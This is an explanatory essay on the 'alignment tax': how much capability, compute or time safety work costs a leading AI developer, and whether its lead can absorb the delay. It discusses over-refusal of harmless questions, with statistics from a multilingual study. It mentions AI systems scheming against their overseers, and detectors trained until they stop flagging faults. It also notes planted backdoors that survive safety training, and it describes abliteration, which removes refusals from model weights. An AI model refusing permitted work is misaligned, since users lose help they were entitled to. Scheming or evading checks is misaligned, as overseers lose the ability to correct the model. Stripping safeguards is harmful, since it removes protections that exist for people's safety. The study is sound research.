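# The alignment tax and whether a leading AI developer can afford it

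## What is the alignment tax, and who pays it?

The alignment tax is the capability an aligned AI system loses, and the extra money, compute or time it needs, compared with an unaligned one. Many papers call it the "safety tax". *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for public-interest institutions that might support alignment work, defines a system as aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer intended. Misalignment in this sense ranges from a chatbot that flatters its users when its developer wanted candour to a very capable system that works towards aims its developer never gave it.

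The alignment tax matters most for frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that build the most capable general-purpose models. The leading developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its current capability. A developer with a six-month lead could in principle spend six months on safety work and still be level with its rival. Few companies would give up their whole lead. The spendable lead is the part a developer is willing to give up for safety after keeping what it thinks it will need later. The size of the tax matters because it helps determine whether the tax fits within the spendable lead.

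The word "tax" is slightly misleading, because the alignment tax is usually paid in developer time, extra compute or lost performance, and not only in money, according to *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

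### Where the idea came from

The early version of the alignment tax was a claim about development time. The EA Forum entry on the subject lists *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page dated 22 February 2017 by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system, while the other cuts every corner. He held that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. For a project that would otherwise take two years, that means one extra year, and for any project longer than four years, it means two. He based this on analogy with other engineering that has to work the first time, such as space probes, not on measurements.

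Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the idea its present place in the field in a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, shared as *AI alignment landscape*. He distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to persuade individual companies and governments to bear it, or help them coordinate so that they bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. A newsletter summary posted under the talk adds that the tax doesn't include the cost of making a system more competent. If a system is trying to do what its operator wants but gets the answer wrong, making it more accurate is ordinary product development.

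A good deal of technical work since then has aimed to reduce the tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, describes a method that adds synthetic data to a model's ordinary training mix and needs no new algorithm or architecture. The paper measures the tax by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general capability, on the reasoning that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when both are low.

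### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives the most useful breakdown of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples are old for the field, but his categories still apply.

A performance tax is the capability a finished model loses by being aligned. On a given task, it is the unaligned model's score minus the aligned model's. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, using human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. The tax can also be negative. Human raters on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, because a raw language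 model continues text whether or not the result is helpful.

A development tax consists of the staff, compute and data that go into making the model aligned. For InstructGPT, that meant writing the training code, hiring and managing the people who rated answers, and paying researchers. Leike guessed that this came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before an aligned model is ready to use. InstructGPT's steps ran in sequence, from collecting prompts and demonstrations to training on human comparisons and testing the result. Each step needed some debugging, and the first pass took about nine months.

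About two years before the InstructGPT work became public, Kokotajlo (2020) drew similar distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives at most a little later. These categories match Leike's closely for performance and time, but less closely for cost, because Kokotajlo includes the expense of running a system, while Leike's development tax covers only building it.

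More importantly, Leike compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of itself, while Kokotajlo compares it with whatever competitors have. A developer can therefore bear a heavy tax in Leike's sense and remain competitive in Kokotajlo's if it is well ahead of its rivals, but not if it is level with them.

Kokotajlo also argued that the kind of competitiveness that would decide a contest over advanced AI depends on how the contest unfolds. If one project's system improves itself so quickly that the first to reach a certain level gains control of events, a rival whose system arrives 100 days later loses, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI systems instead take over the world economy over decades, a delay hardly matters, and the designs that combine quality with low cost prevail. In a long struggle between powerful factions that rely on AI advisers, the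 quality of the advice matters much more than its price. Kokotajlo offered these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why there is no fixed way to convert a tax of, say, three months' delay into a tax of 10% on performance.

### Pricing a weaker model in compute

Benchmark points are an awkward unit for the alignment tax because it is hard to say what a company loses when its model drops from 80 to 77 on a reasoning test. Leike proposed a more natural unit, the extra compute the aligned model needs at inference (while it is answering) to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more compute, the tax is T%.

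The simplest way to use such compute is to draw several answers and keep the best. A model that must always draw two answers to match its unaligned counterpart uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, the model needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks. The tax is then 30%, because the unaligned model also produces one answer to each of those tasks and only three of the four are extra. Leike arrives at 40% because he multiplies 10% by four instead of three. In general, drawing *n* answers on a share *f* of tasks adds *f* × (*n* − 1) times the unaligned model's compute.

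This method expresses a loss of quality in money, so the performance tax can be compared with other running costs. It has limits that Leike does not dwell on in his post. A person or program must be able to tell which answer is best, and repeated attempts recover only what the model can still do some of the time. If safety training has removed an ability altogether, or if the model refuses a legitimate request on every attempt, no amount of extra compute will help.

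### Three different costs under one name

Estimates of the tax also differ because "alignment" refers to different things in different papers. At least three are in circulation.

The technical literature most often studies the tax from refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021, and traces later work up to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The tax is usually defined as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the score on a set of general tests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the score on reasoning alone, and counts a tax only if that score falls.

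Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, took four finished models and made a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed. They gave both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the alignment tax as the share of comparisons that the altered copy won. Refusals explained only part of this tax. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models refused hardly more often than their copies in most settings, but their answers were still judged less helpful, mainly because they were less complete and harder to act on. The tax was generally higher for users writing in languages other than English. A win rate shows how often an answer is worse, but not by how much.

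Any such figure can look low because the aligned model is hardly safer than the unaligned one. This happened with one of the four models in that study, Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose refusals failed to engage in certain languages. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an independent preprint, avoids the problem by setting a tolerable failure rate on a chosen test in advance, then measuring how much capability the model loses in reaching it. It treats each risk separately, since curing flattery may reduce capability by a different amount than curing deception. This is a better definition than simple subtraction, but few of the existing numbers meet it. Canale also found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target changes as models grow.

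Safeguards against misuse, such as filters, monitoring and access limits, are a separate expense from aligning the model, and they can leave the model itself unchanged. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Midjourney and Stable Diffusion launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Customers may not care whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter, but the developer budgets for the two separately and can often loosen a filter in an afternoon.

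The remaining meaning is assurance that a very capable system is not pursuing aims of its own. The largest part of the tax here is the work of checking whether it is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the central difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motives is that developers cannot test for success both safely and directly. A direct test of whether a system would turn on its operators if it had the chance would require giving it the chance. Developers must rely on indirect evidence instead, and nobody has established how much would be enough.

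In one small-scale experiment on this problem, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, in open models of five sizes. Safety training removed the behaviour with between 128 and 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes when the trainer didn't. A planted backdoor in a modest model is a crude stand-in for a system with its own aims, but the gap between fixing a known fault and ruling out an unknown one is likely to be wider in such a system.

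Most measurements of the alignment tax concern refusal training and safeguards, while the strategic argument about whether a leader can afford to slow down and be careful concerns assurance. A finding that refusal training lowers a model's score on a mathematics test by two points is therefore little evidence of whether a six-month lead is long enough. Leike warned that the techniques that align present models will at some point stop working on more capable ones, in which case speeding up today's procedure would not shorten the delay for those later models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, takes a compatible view from the technical side, finding that alignment-tax studies measure distinct aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

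### Why a developer without rivals may still decline to pay

Users bear the alignment tax when answers get worse, the developer bears it through spending on staff and compute, and both lose something when a release is delayed. A crowded market makes these burdens much heavier. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there, because customers who buy access to a model through an API can easily switch suppliers.

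A developer with no rivals would still bear the costs of alignment. Customers value a weaker model less, even when they have no alternative, and some will buy less of it or none. A large development bill also makes the investment less attractive. If customers would pay $10 million a day for the unaligned model (an invented figure), 90 more days of safety work would delay part of $900 million in revenue and forfeit the rest. A monopolist can more easily afford the alignment tax than a company in a close race, but it still needs a reason to pay, such as concern about the harm its system might do, or a law.

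A developer faces less pressure to keep the tax low when it is not selling the system. Leike's example is an AI that does alignment research in-house. If that research would cost 1% of the next model's budget before tax, even a 1,000% tax would raise it only to 11%. This holds only if the next generation does not carry a much higher performance tax than the present one, since otherwise the taxes compound. Delay is still a problem, because if alignment research cannot keep up with capabilities, the alternative is to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike expected to be a very difficult coordination problem.

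## Why does the size of the tax decide whether a lead makes AI safer?

The case for wanting a careful developer to be well ahead of its rivals is that a long enough lead makes advanced AI safer by giving the developer time for safety work. A developer that is level with its rivals cannot accept the delay this work brings, because a less careful rival would build advanced AI first.

A lead makes AI safer only if the delay caused by alignment work falls within a certain range. The lead doesn't help if the developer could have accepted that delay without it, and it helps little if the delay is much longer than the lead.

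### Small, moderate and huge taxes

If safety work adds a week or two to a project, even a developer tied with its rivals can accept the delay, just as it does when a training run fails and has to be restarted. A lead then makes almost no difference to safety, which depends instead on whether developers know how to do the work and bother to do it.

Some writers think the tax is about this small. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, when the US starts with about ten times China's computing power. Aschenbrenner goes further in *Want to win the AGI race?*, arguing that society cares so much about safety that the ability to align a system may be what limits its deployment. If so, solving alignment could be very profitable and help the developer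 win.

Both claims are narrower than they appear. The 1–2% figure is for particular policy proposals, which require far less than assurance that a superhuman system has no aims of its own. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if customers and governments can tell an aligned system from one that merely passes its tests. If they can't, they will reward developers for looking safe, which is easier than being safe. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is also optimistic, but warns that people may treat a good plan as an excuse to go at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plan failed. A developer that expects a tiny tax has little reason to protect its lead for safety's sake, and may have no lead left if the real tax turns out to be a six-month delay.

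A lead matters most when the tax is moderate, say between a few weeks and a year, because only a developer that is ahead can then absorb the delay and stay in front. For any project of two years or more, Yudkowsky's estimate is at or above the top of this range. According to a note published with Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list written in 2017, staying ahead despite such a delay would require a safety-conscious group that can hope to reach advanced AI with more than a year of lead, counting its unpublished ideas, and with good enough security to avoid losing that lead at once.

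A huge tax exceeds any lead a company is likely to have. If assurance takes five years and the nearest rival is eight months behind, the leader must either skip most of the work or be overtaken while doing it. Kokotajlo now takes a similar view in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, arguing that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that developers will not have that time on the current trajectory.

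If the alignment tax is a delay longer than any company's lead, governments may still be able to secure enough time for safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time political will could secure. Strong international cooperation would give about ten years, and action by the US government one to three years. Without either, a willing leading company has only its own lead, which Greenblatt estimates at two to nine months. A two-year tax would therefore exceed the company's lead, but perhaps not the time the government could secure.

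### The condition for affording the tax

A leader can afford the tax if

*T* − *R* ≤ *S*

where all three quantities are in months. *T* is the leader's own tax, the delay it accepts in order to make its system safe. *R* is the delay that its rival accepts for safety over the same period. *S* is the leader's spendable lead, its whole lead less its reserve.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and wants to stay at least two months ahead, so it can give up six. Its alignment tax is nine months, meaning safety work would delay it by that long. If the rival does no safety work, the tax is three months more than the leader can give up. If the rival spends four months on safety, the leader loses only five months of its lead and stays three months ahead, one more than it wanted.

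The condition has to hold against every rival that could overtake the leader, because a careless company in third place may be more dangerous than a careful one in second. Suppose a rival is nine months behind and does no safety work. It would draw level just as the leader finished its own safety work, and the leader's two-month reserve would be gone.

If every developer bears the same tax, *R* equals *T* and the left side of the condition is zero. Even a ten-year tax then uses up none of the lead, because every developer is delayed by the same amount. This is the attraction of a common rule, a limit or safety duty that binds all competitors. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. No company's lead could absorb a ten-year delay, but in the scenario the delay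 applies to every company.

Even a shared rule has drawbacks. It delays any benefits of the technology for everyone, and developers not bound by it gain time on those that are. If the rule requires the same tests of everyone, it may also delay a small company by more months than a large one, in which case *R* and *T* still differ.

### How much safety does a month of lead buy?

Nobody knows how large the tax will be for very capable systems, so the value of a lead depends on how likely each size is. The following probabilities are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose there is

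- a 30% chance that the tax is at most half a month
- a 40% chance that it lies between half a month and 12 months, with every value in that range equally likely
- a 30% chance that it is unpayable out of any lead.

Suppose also that rivals pay nothing, and that any developer can absorb half a month's delay without needing a lead. With no lead, safety is then affordable in 30% of cases. For a spendable lead of *S* months, between half a month and 12, the chance is

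30% + 40% × (*S* − 0.5) / 11.5

because 11.5 months is the width of the middle range. A spendable lead of three months gives about 39%, six months about 49%, and 12 months 70%. Each month adds about 3.5 percentage points within the middle range. The first half-month adds nothing, since the developer could have absorbed that much anyway, and months beyond the twelfth add nothing because the remaining cases are all unpayable.

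The same method shows why two people can agree on the length of a lead but disagree about its value. The numbers in this table are also invented. The three percentages in the first column are the chances that the tax is small, moderate or too large to cover, and the other columns show the chance that the lead covers the tax.

| Small / moderate / unpayable | No lead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
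|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 30% | 39% | 49% | 70% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 80% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 10% | 27% | 48% | 90% |
| 5 / 10 / 85 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% |

A full year of spendable lead adds only ten points for both the optimist (second row) and the pessimist (last row), but 80 points for someone who thinks the tax is probably moderate. A lead is therefore worth most to people who put much of their probability on the middle range, and anyone who argues for protecting one company's lead on safety grounds is implicitly making a claim about the size of the tax.

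Time that rivals spend on safety works like extra lead. With the original probabilities, a leader with three months to spend has a 39% chance of having enough time to make its AI safe if its rivals spend none. If they would match the first three months it spends, the chance rises to 49%, the same as with a six-month lead. A common rule that made every developer spend up to 12 months on safety would give even a developer with no lead a 70% chance.

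The example oversimplifies by treating safety as all or nothing. Six months of work towards a two-year tax may still remove some of the danger. The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a self-described very rough draft, addresses this situation. It advises a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months to spend most of that lead on safety, though it concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome. If partial work helps, extra months have some value even when the tax is huge, and the lead matters somewhat more to pessimists than the last row suggests.

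### Premises that could fail

The condition measures everything in months, but lost performance and higher running costs can't be converted into months of delay at a fixed rate. A safe system that costs 20% more to run is more expensive every day it is in use, so a lead that can be used only once may not make up for it.

A month of safety work is probably more useful once a developer has the dangerous system, or something close to it, because researchers can then study it directly and use capable AI to help them. A developer that uses up its lead on safety work years before that point may gain little from it.

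The leader also needs to know roughly how large the tax is before it can decide to accept it, and Soares's list gives reasons to doubt that it will know. He imagined a group that could get its system to improve itself within a year if it ignored the consequences, and asked what discoveries might force the group to stop and rebuild. The group might want an alarm that sounds when the system thinks about certain subjects, but find that the system's internal processing is too opaque to classify or that monitoring slows the system down intolerably. Forbidding the system to think about deceiving people might destroy its ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions, because that also requires some model of what they believe. Making the system harder to trick or blackmail could take many more months of redesign and retraining.

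Soares wrote these as illustrations and said they were neither complete nor especially representative. He thought the real trouble would start earlier, when developers couldn't understand or correct their system at all. The examples are one researcher's speculation about a system that did not exist, so they can't show that the tax is large, but they illustrate how a developer might learn its size only by doing the safety work. Five months into a six-month lead, a team may find a fault that would take another year to fix, leaving it with an unsafe system and one month of lead. The team may also stop too soon. Soares warned that a team which keeps removing the symptoms of a problem will eventually stop its detectors from flagging the problem without making the system safe.

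Two of the priorities in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under the direct control of the US government, address this uncertainty. The project should continually assess whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and it should remain able to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests it is not. This is sensible advice for a company too, but harder to follow, because a company that turns away lets its rivals pass unless they turn away as well.

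A leader that knows the size of the tax and can afford it must also be willing to pay it. *Ten people on the inside* considers AI companies where only a handful of staff, with a minimal budget, work seriously on the risk from misaligned AI. The spendable lead of such a company is close to zero even if it is two years ahead of everyone else. In the invented example, its chance of paying for safety stays at 30%, and could be lower, since an indifferent company may skip even small precautions. Whether being further ahead makes a developer more willing to pay is a separate question.

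The lead must also last until the developer needs it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states competing to deploy a technology that endangers both. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that starts behind may catch up or overtake the other. A company can lose its lead through the same kind of luck, or through theft, leaks and departing staff. The argument depends on the lead a developer will have when systems become dangerous, but outsiders can observe only the lead it has today.

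How the leader got ahead also matters, so two developers with six-month leads can be in quite different positions. If the leader's rivals slowed down, it has more time to work, and dangerous systems won't arrive any sooner. If the leader sped up, it has brought the dangerous period closer for everyone, and its rivals may speed up in response.

Finally, the tax may recur with each new generation of a model. If each of the next four generations needs three months of safety work that rivals skip, the total is 12 months. A six-month lead covers only two generations, unless the leader is improving faster than its rivals and can rebuild its lead in between.

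The usual hope is that a sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI could take over the safety work, so people would have to get it right only until then. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* examines what this would require. The AI systems must not be scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them). They must also be good at aligning the next generation, gaining more time for alignment and making strategic decisions, including where answers are hard to check. Even after the handover, aligning the next generation would still take time.

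### Why a leader might hold some lead back

The *AI 2040* roadmap advises the leading company to develop its systems until they can automate both AI research and safety research, then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing the research over to them. The main reason to keep some of the lead in reserve is that, after the handover, the AI systems would have to stay ahead of less careful competitors while making each successor safe, or find a way to hold those competitors back. If the company had already used up its whole lead, its AI systems would face the same race it had been trying to escape.

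*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress would accelerate after a handover to AI systems, but that systems with human values might slow it again within a couple of weeks, for fear that the pace would lead to human extinction. These systems might also be better than people at negotiating with rivals and building the tools that make agreements work. If so, they could get their rivals to slow down too, and would need only a small reserve of time. If the negotiations failed, they could slow down only for as long as the reserve lasted.

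A reserve also protects against mistakes made before the handover. The leader may have underestimated the tax, or overestimated how far behind its rivals are. A developer could see signs that its systems are scheming and signs that rivals are catching up at the same time. According to the roadmap, the first are a reason to pause for longer and the second are a reason to pause for less time.

Keeping part of a lead in reserve leaves a developer less time to make its current AI safe. In the invented example, a developer that is six months ahead and reserves two months has four left, and its chance of having enough time falls from about 49% to about 42%. The reserve is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that later generations stay safe by at least about a sixth, for example from 60% to 70%.

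## How much capability do current models lose to alignment training?

Measured effects range from a loss of about half of a model's reasoning score to a gain. Much of that spread comes from how researchers trained the model and which unaligned model they compared it with.

Researchers usually measure the loss by subtracting a model's score after alignment training from its score before, so the result depends on when they take the first score. For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* takes it just before safety training, which leaves out any losses from earlier stages. A loss in points can also understate the loss in capability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average, so a fall from 45% to 35% removes half of the model's advantage over guessing.

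### Choosing the unaligned model

A chatbot is trained in several stages, so several models could serve as the "before" model in a comparison. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text. A helpful-only model also follows instructions, but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Researchers who have neither can remove the refusals from a finished model.

Suppose a pretrained model scores 60 on some test, the helpful-only version 75 and the released version 73 (invented figures). Measured against the pretrained model, the alignment tax is −13 points, because this comparison counts everything that instruction training added as a gain from alignment. The tax is two points when measured against the helpful-only model, and this is the figure a company needs if it wants to know what it would gain by dropping refusals.

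Yoon and colleagues, whose study of safety costs across languages appeared in August 2026, considered all three baselines. They rejected pretrained models because these often fail to produce coherent dialogue. A helpful-only model would have been ideal, but developers withhold them, and outsiders can't be sure that they are free of safety training. That left removing the refusals, by a method known as abliteration. It compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a single direction, *r*, associated with refusing. It then changes the relevant weight matrices from *W* to

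*W*′ = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*

where *r* has length one. The altered matrices can no longer write anything along that direction. The method needs no further training, so no new data can make the copy more or less helpful for unrelated reasons.

The result is still an imperfect stand-in for a model that never had safety training. On a test of prompts designed to get round refusals, removing refusals raised the share of unsafe English answers from 5% to 84% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 8% to 30% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The Llama copy evidently kept much of its caution, so comparing against it may understate the tax. The procedure can also damage a model, which makes the tax look smaller than it was. Gemma 3's average score on a set of ordinary multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2 after its refusals were removed, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 69.2 to 65.5. (One of the paper's captions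 describes such gaps as losses from safety alignment, but the aligned models score higher.)

Frontier developers could measure how much refusal training reduces a model's ability in coding or mathematics by comparing it with a helpful-only version, which lacks that training. They have such versions because they use them in safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists helpful-only variants among the methods for dangerous-capability tests, and Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while training it. These tests measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, for instance in biology. Outsiders can compare the two versions' general abilities only if developers publish ordinary test scores for both, so most public estimates come from open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter.

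### The early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They used one of the mildest forms of alignment, putting a 4,600-word prompt before each task. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

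On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt significantly lowered the smaller models' scores, presumably because it confused them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores, with no clear trend by model size. Small changes to the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so an alignment tax of a point or two on such a test may mean very little.

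These results are encouraging for large models, but they concern a prompt and a version of the model trained to imitate the prompt's effect, neither of which involved training on human feedback. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive alignment might still reduce capability.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more intensive case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on examples of good answers. It then had people rank the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used that model's predictions as a reward for further training. Scores fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation.

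The repair was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time. In simplified form, the model learned to maximise

reward − *β* × (drift from its starting point) + *γ* × (fit to pretraining text)

With *γ*, the weight on pretraining data, set to zero, the model's benchmark scores dropped. With *γ* at 27.8 and eight times as many pretraining examples as reward-training episodes, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered part of the loss on the other tests, though it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Human raters liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained with *γ* at zero. Raising *β* instead, which increases the penalty for moving away from the starting model, reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

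This suggests that much of InstructGPT's alignment tax came from forgetting. Long training on a narrow set of data made the model lose some of what it had learned from other data, which can happen whether or not the aim is alignment.

### Reasoning models and the "safety tax"

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest well-documented losses. It examines three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, LIMO and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All three started as the same Qwen model but were trained to reason on different data.

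That earlier training had already made the models less safe. For s1.1, it raised average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also raised the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then tried to restore safety by training each model for five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal paired harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain had long chains of reasoning.

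DirectRefusal cut s1.1's rate of harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also lowered the model's average accuracy to 32.5%, below its level before reasoning training. With SafeChain, average accuracy was 56.3% and the rate of harmful answers was 30.8%. The table gives results for all three models, with accuracy measured on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
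|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek distilled | DirectRefusal | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek distilled | SafeChain | 55.6% → 54.5% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.5% → 34.8% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of training. The table supports a weaker claim. On every model, DirectRefusal improved safety more than SafeChain did and reduced accuracy more, but the accuracy lost for a given gain in safety varied a great deal. The DeepSeek model lost one point of accuracy with SafeChain, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written that dataset. LIMO lost eight points with the same data and became very slightly more harmful.

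A competent developer would probably lose less capability. The safety data contained no ordinary problems of the kind that repaired InstructGPT, and five passes through the same canned thought may have taught the models to stop thinking early. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the loss, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter reasoning traces gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. Training s1.1 also took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the development tax was tiny while the performance tax was enormous. A company with a valuable model would happily spend more on development to reduce the performance tax.

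Some of the smaller losses may also be noise. Training on SafeChain data lowered s1.1's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by ten points, but the test has only 30 problems, so the loss amounts to three problems. The SafeChain paper had reported that the data improved reasoning on some tests. Later methods have reduced the loss, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a slight one remains.

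### Harmless questions in six languages

Tests of mathematics or science rarely trigger a model's refusals. They can detect side effects of safety training, such as forgetting, but largely miss cases where the model refuses a legitimate question because it sounds dangerous, like how to "kill" a computer process. Yoon and colleagues studied this second kind of loss.

The main comparison tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Qwen3 (32 billion), each against a copy of itself without refusals. The questions came from three sets, 100 from each, and were translated from English into five other languages. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The table shows how often the copy without refusals won, averaged over the three sets. A result of 50% means the two versions were equally helpful overall.

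| Language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 28% | 18% | 57% |
| Chinese | 44% | 34% | 34% | 56% |
| Vietnamese | 52% | 40% | 38% | 47% |
| Arabic | 55% | 41% | 37% | 44% |
| Korean | 54% | 41% | 38% | 44% |
| Thai | 49% | 41% | 39% | 45% |

(The paper contains two inconsistent sets of results for Qwen3. These are the ones it uses in its checks.)

Of the 24 figures the paper calls costs, 18 are below 50%, which means the judge usually found the safety-trained model more helpful, even on questions chosen to provoke refusals. Safety training may have improved the answers, or removing refusals may have damaged the copies. Damage plausibly explains part of Gemma 3's result, given how much its copy lost on ordinary tests. The absolute figures are therefore weak evidence about the size of the tax.

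Differences between languages are more reliable, because damage that affects every language equally cancels out. Speakers of the other five languages fared worse than English speakers by an average of 19 percentage points with Gemma 3 and 11 with Qwen2.5. The average difference was under one point with Llama 3.3, and with Qwen3 English speakers fared worse by an average of ten points. So the claim that people who don't use English lose more capability is well supported for two of the four models.

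For those two, the gap remained but was about 30% smaller when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On 300 ordinary requests that didn't sound dangerous, it fell from 19 points to six for Gemma 3 and vanished for Qwen2.5, which suggests that most of it comes from questions near the boundary of what a model will refuse. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese who judged about 100 pairs each mostly agreed with the AI judge.

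Refusals account for much of the loss on the hardest set of questions. Gemma 3 refused 22 of the 100 in English and 53 in Vietnamese, while its copy refused none in either language. Tests of graduate-level science don't measure what users lose when a model refuses to answer a reasonable question.

The researchers also ran a cleaner experiment that didn't involve removing refusals. They trained two versions of a small, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One version also got 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 English safety-training examples. On harmless questions in English, the version without safety training won 58% of the time, so safety training made answers in English somewhat less helpful. But in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the version without safety training won only 40–44% of the time.

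Yoon and colleagues attribute such low figures for the Qwen3 family to its safety training not taking effect outside English. That would explain a result near 50%, where the two versions behave alike, but not one near 40%. That explanation also fits poorly with their own safety test, in which the larger Qwen3 model answered unsafely at most about 10% of the time in any of the six languages, compared with 7% in English.

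### Negative taxes

In the best-known example of a negative tax, human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3. The preference was stronger when the models were the same size. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

InstructGPT could lose points on standard tests and still please its users because the tests didn't resemble what people used it for. According to Ouyang and colleagues, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. On tasks that required the model to use only the information it was given, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The main training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2%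 of the compute used to train GPT-3.

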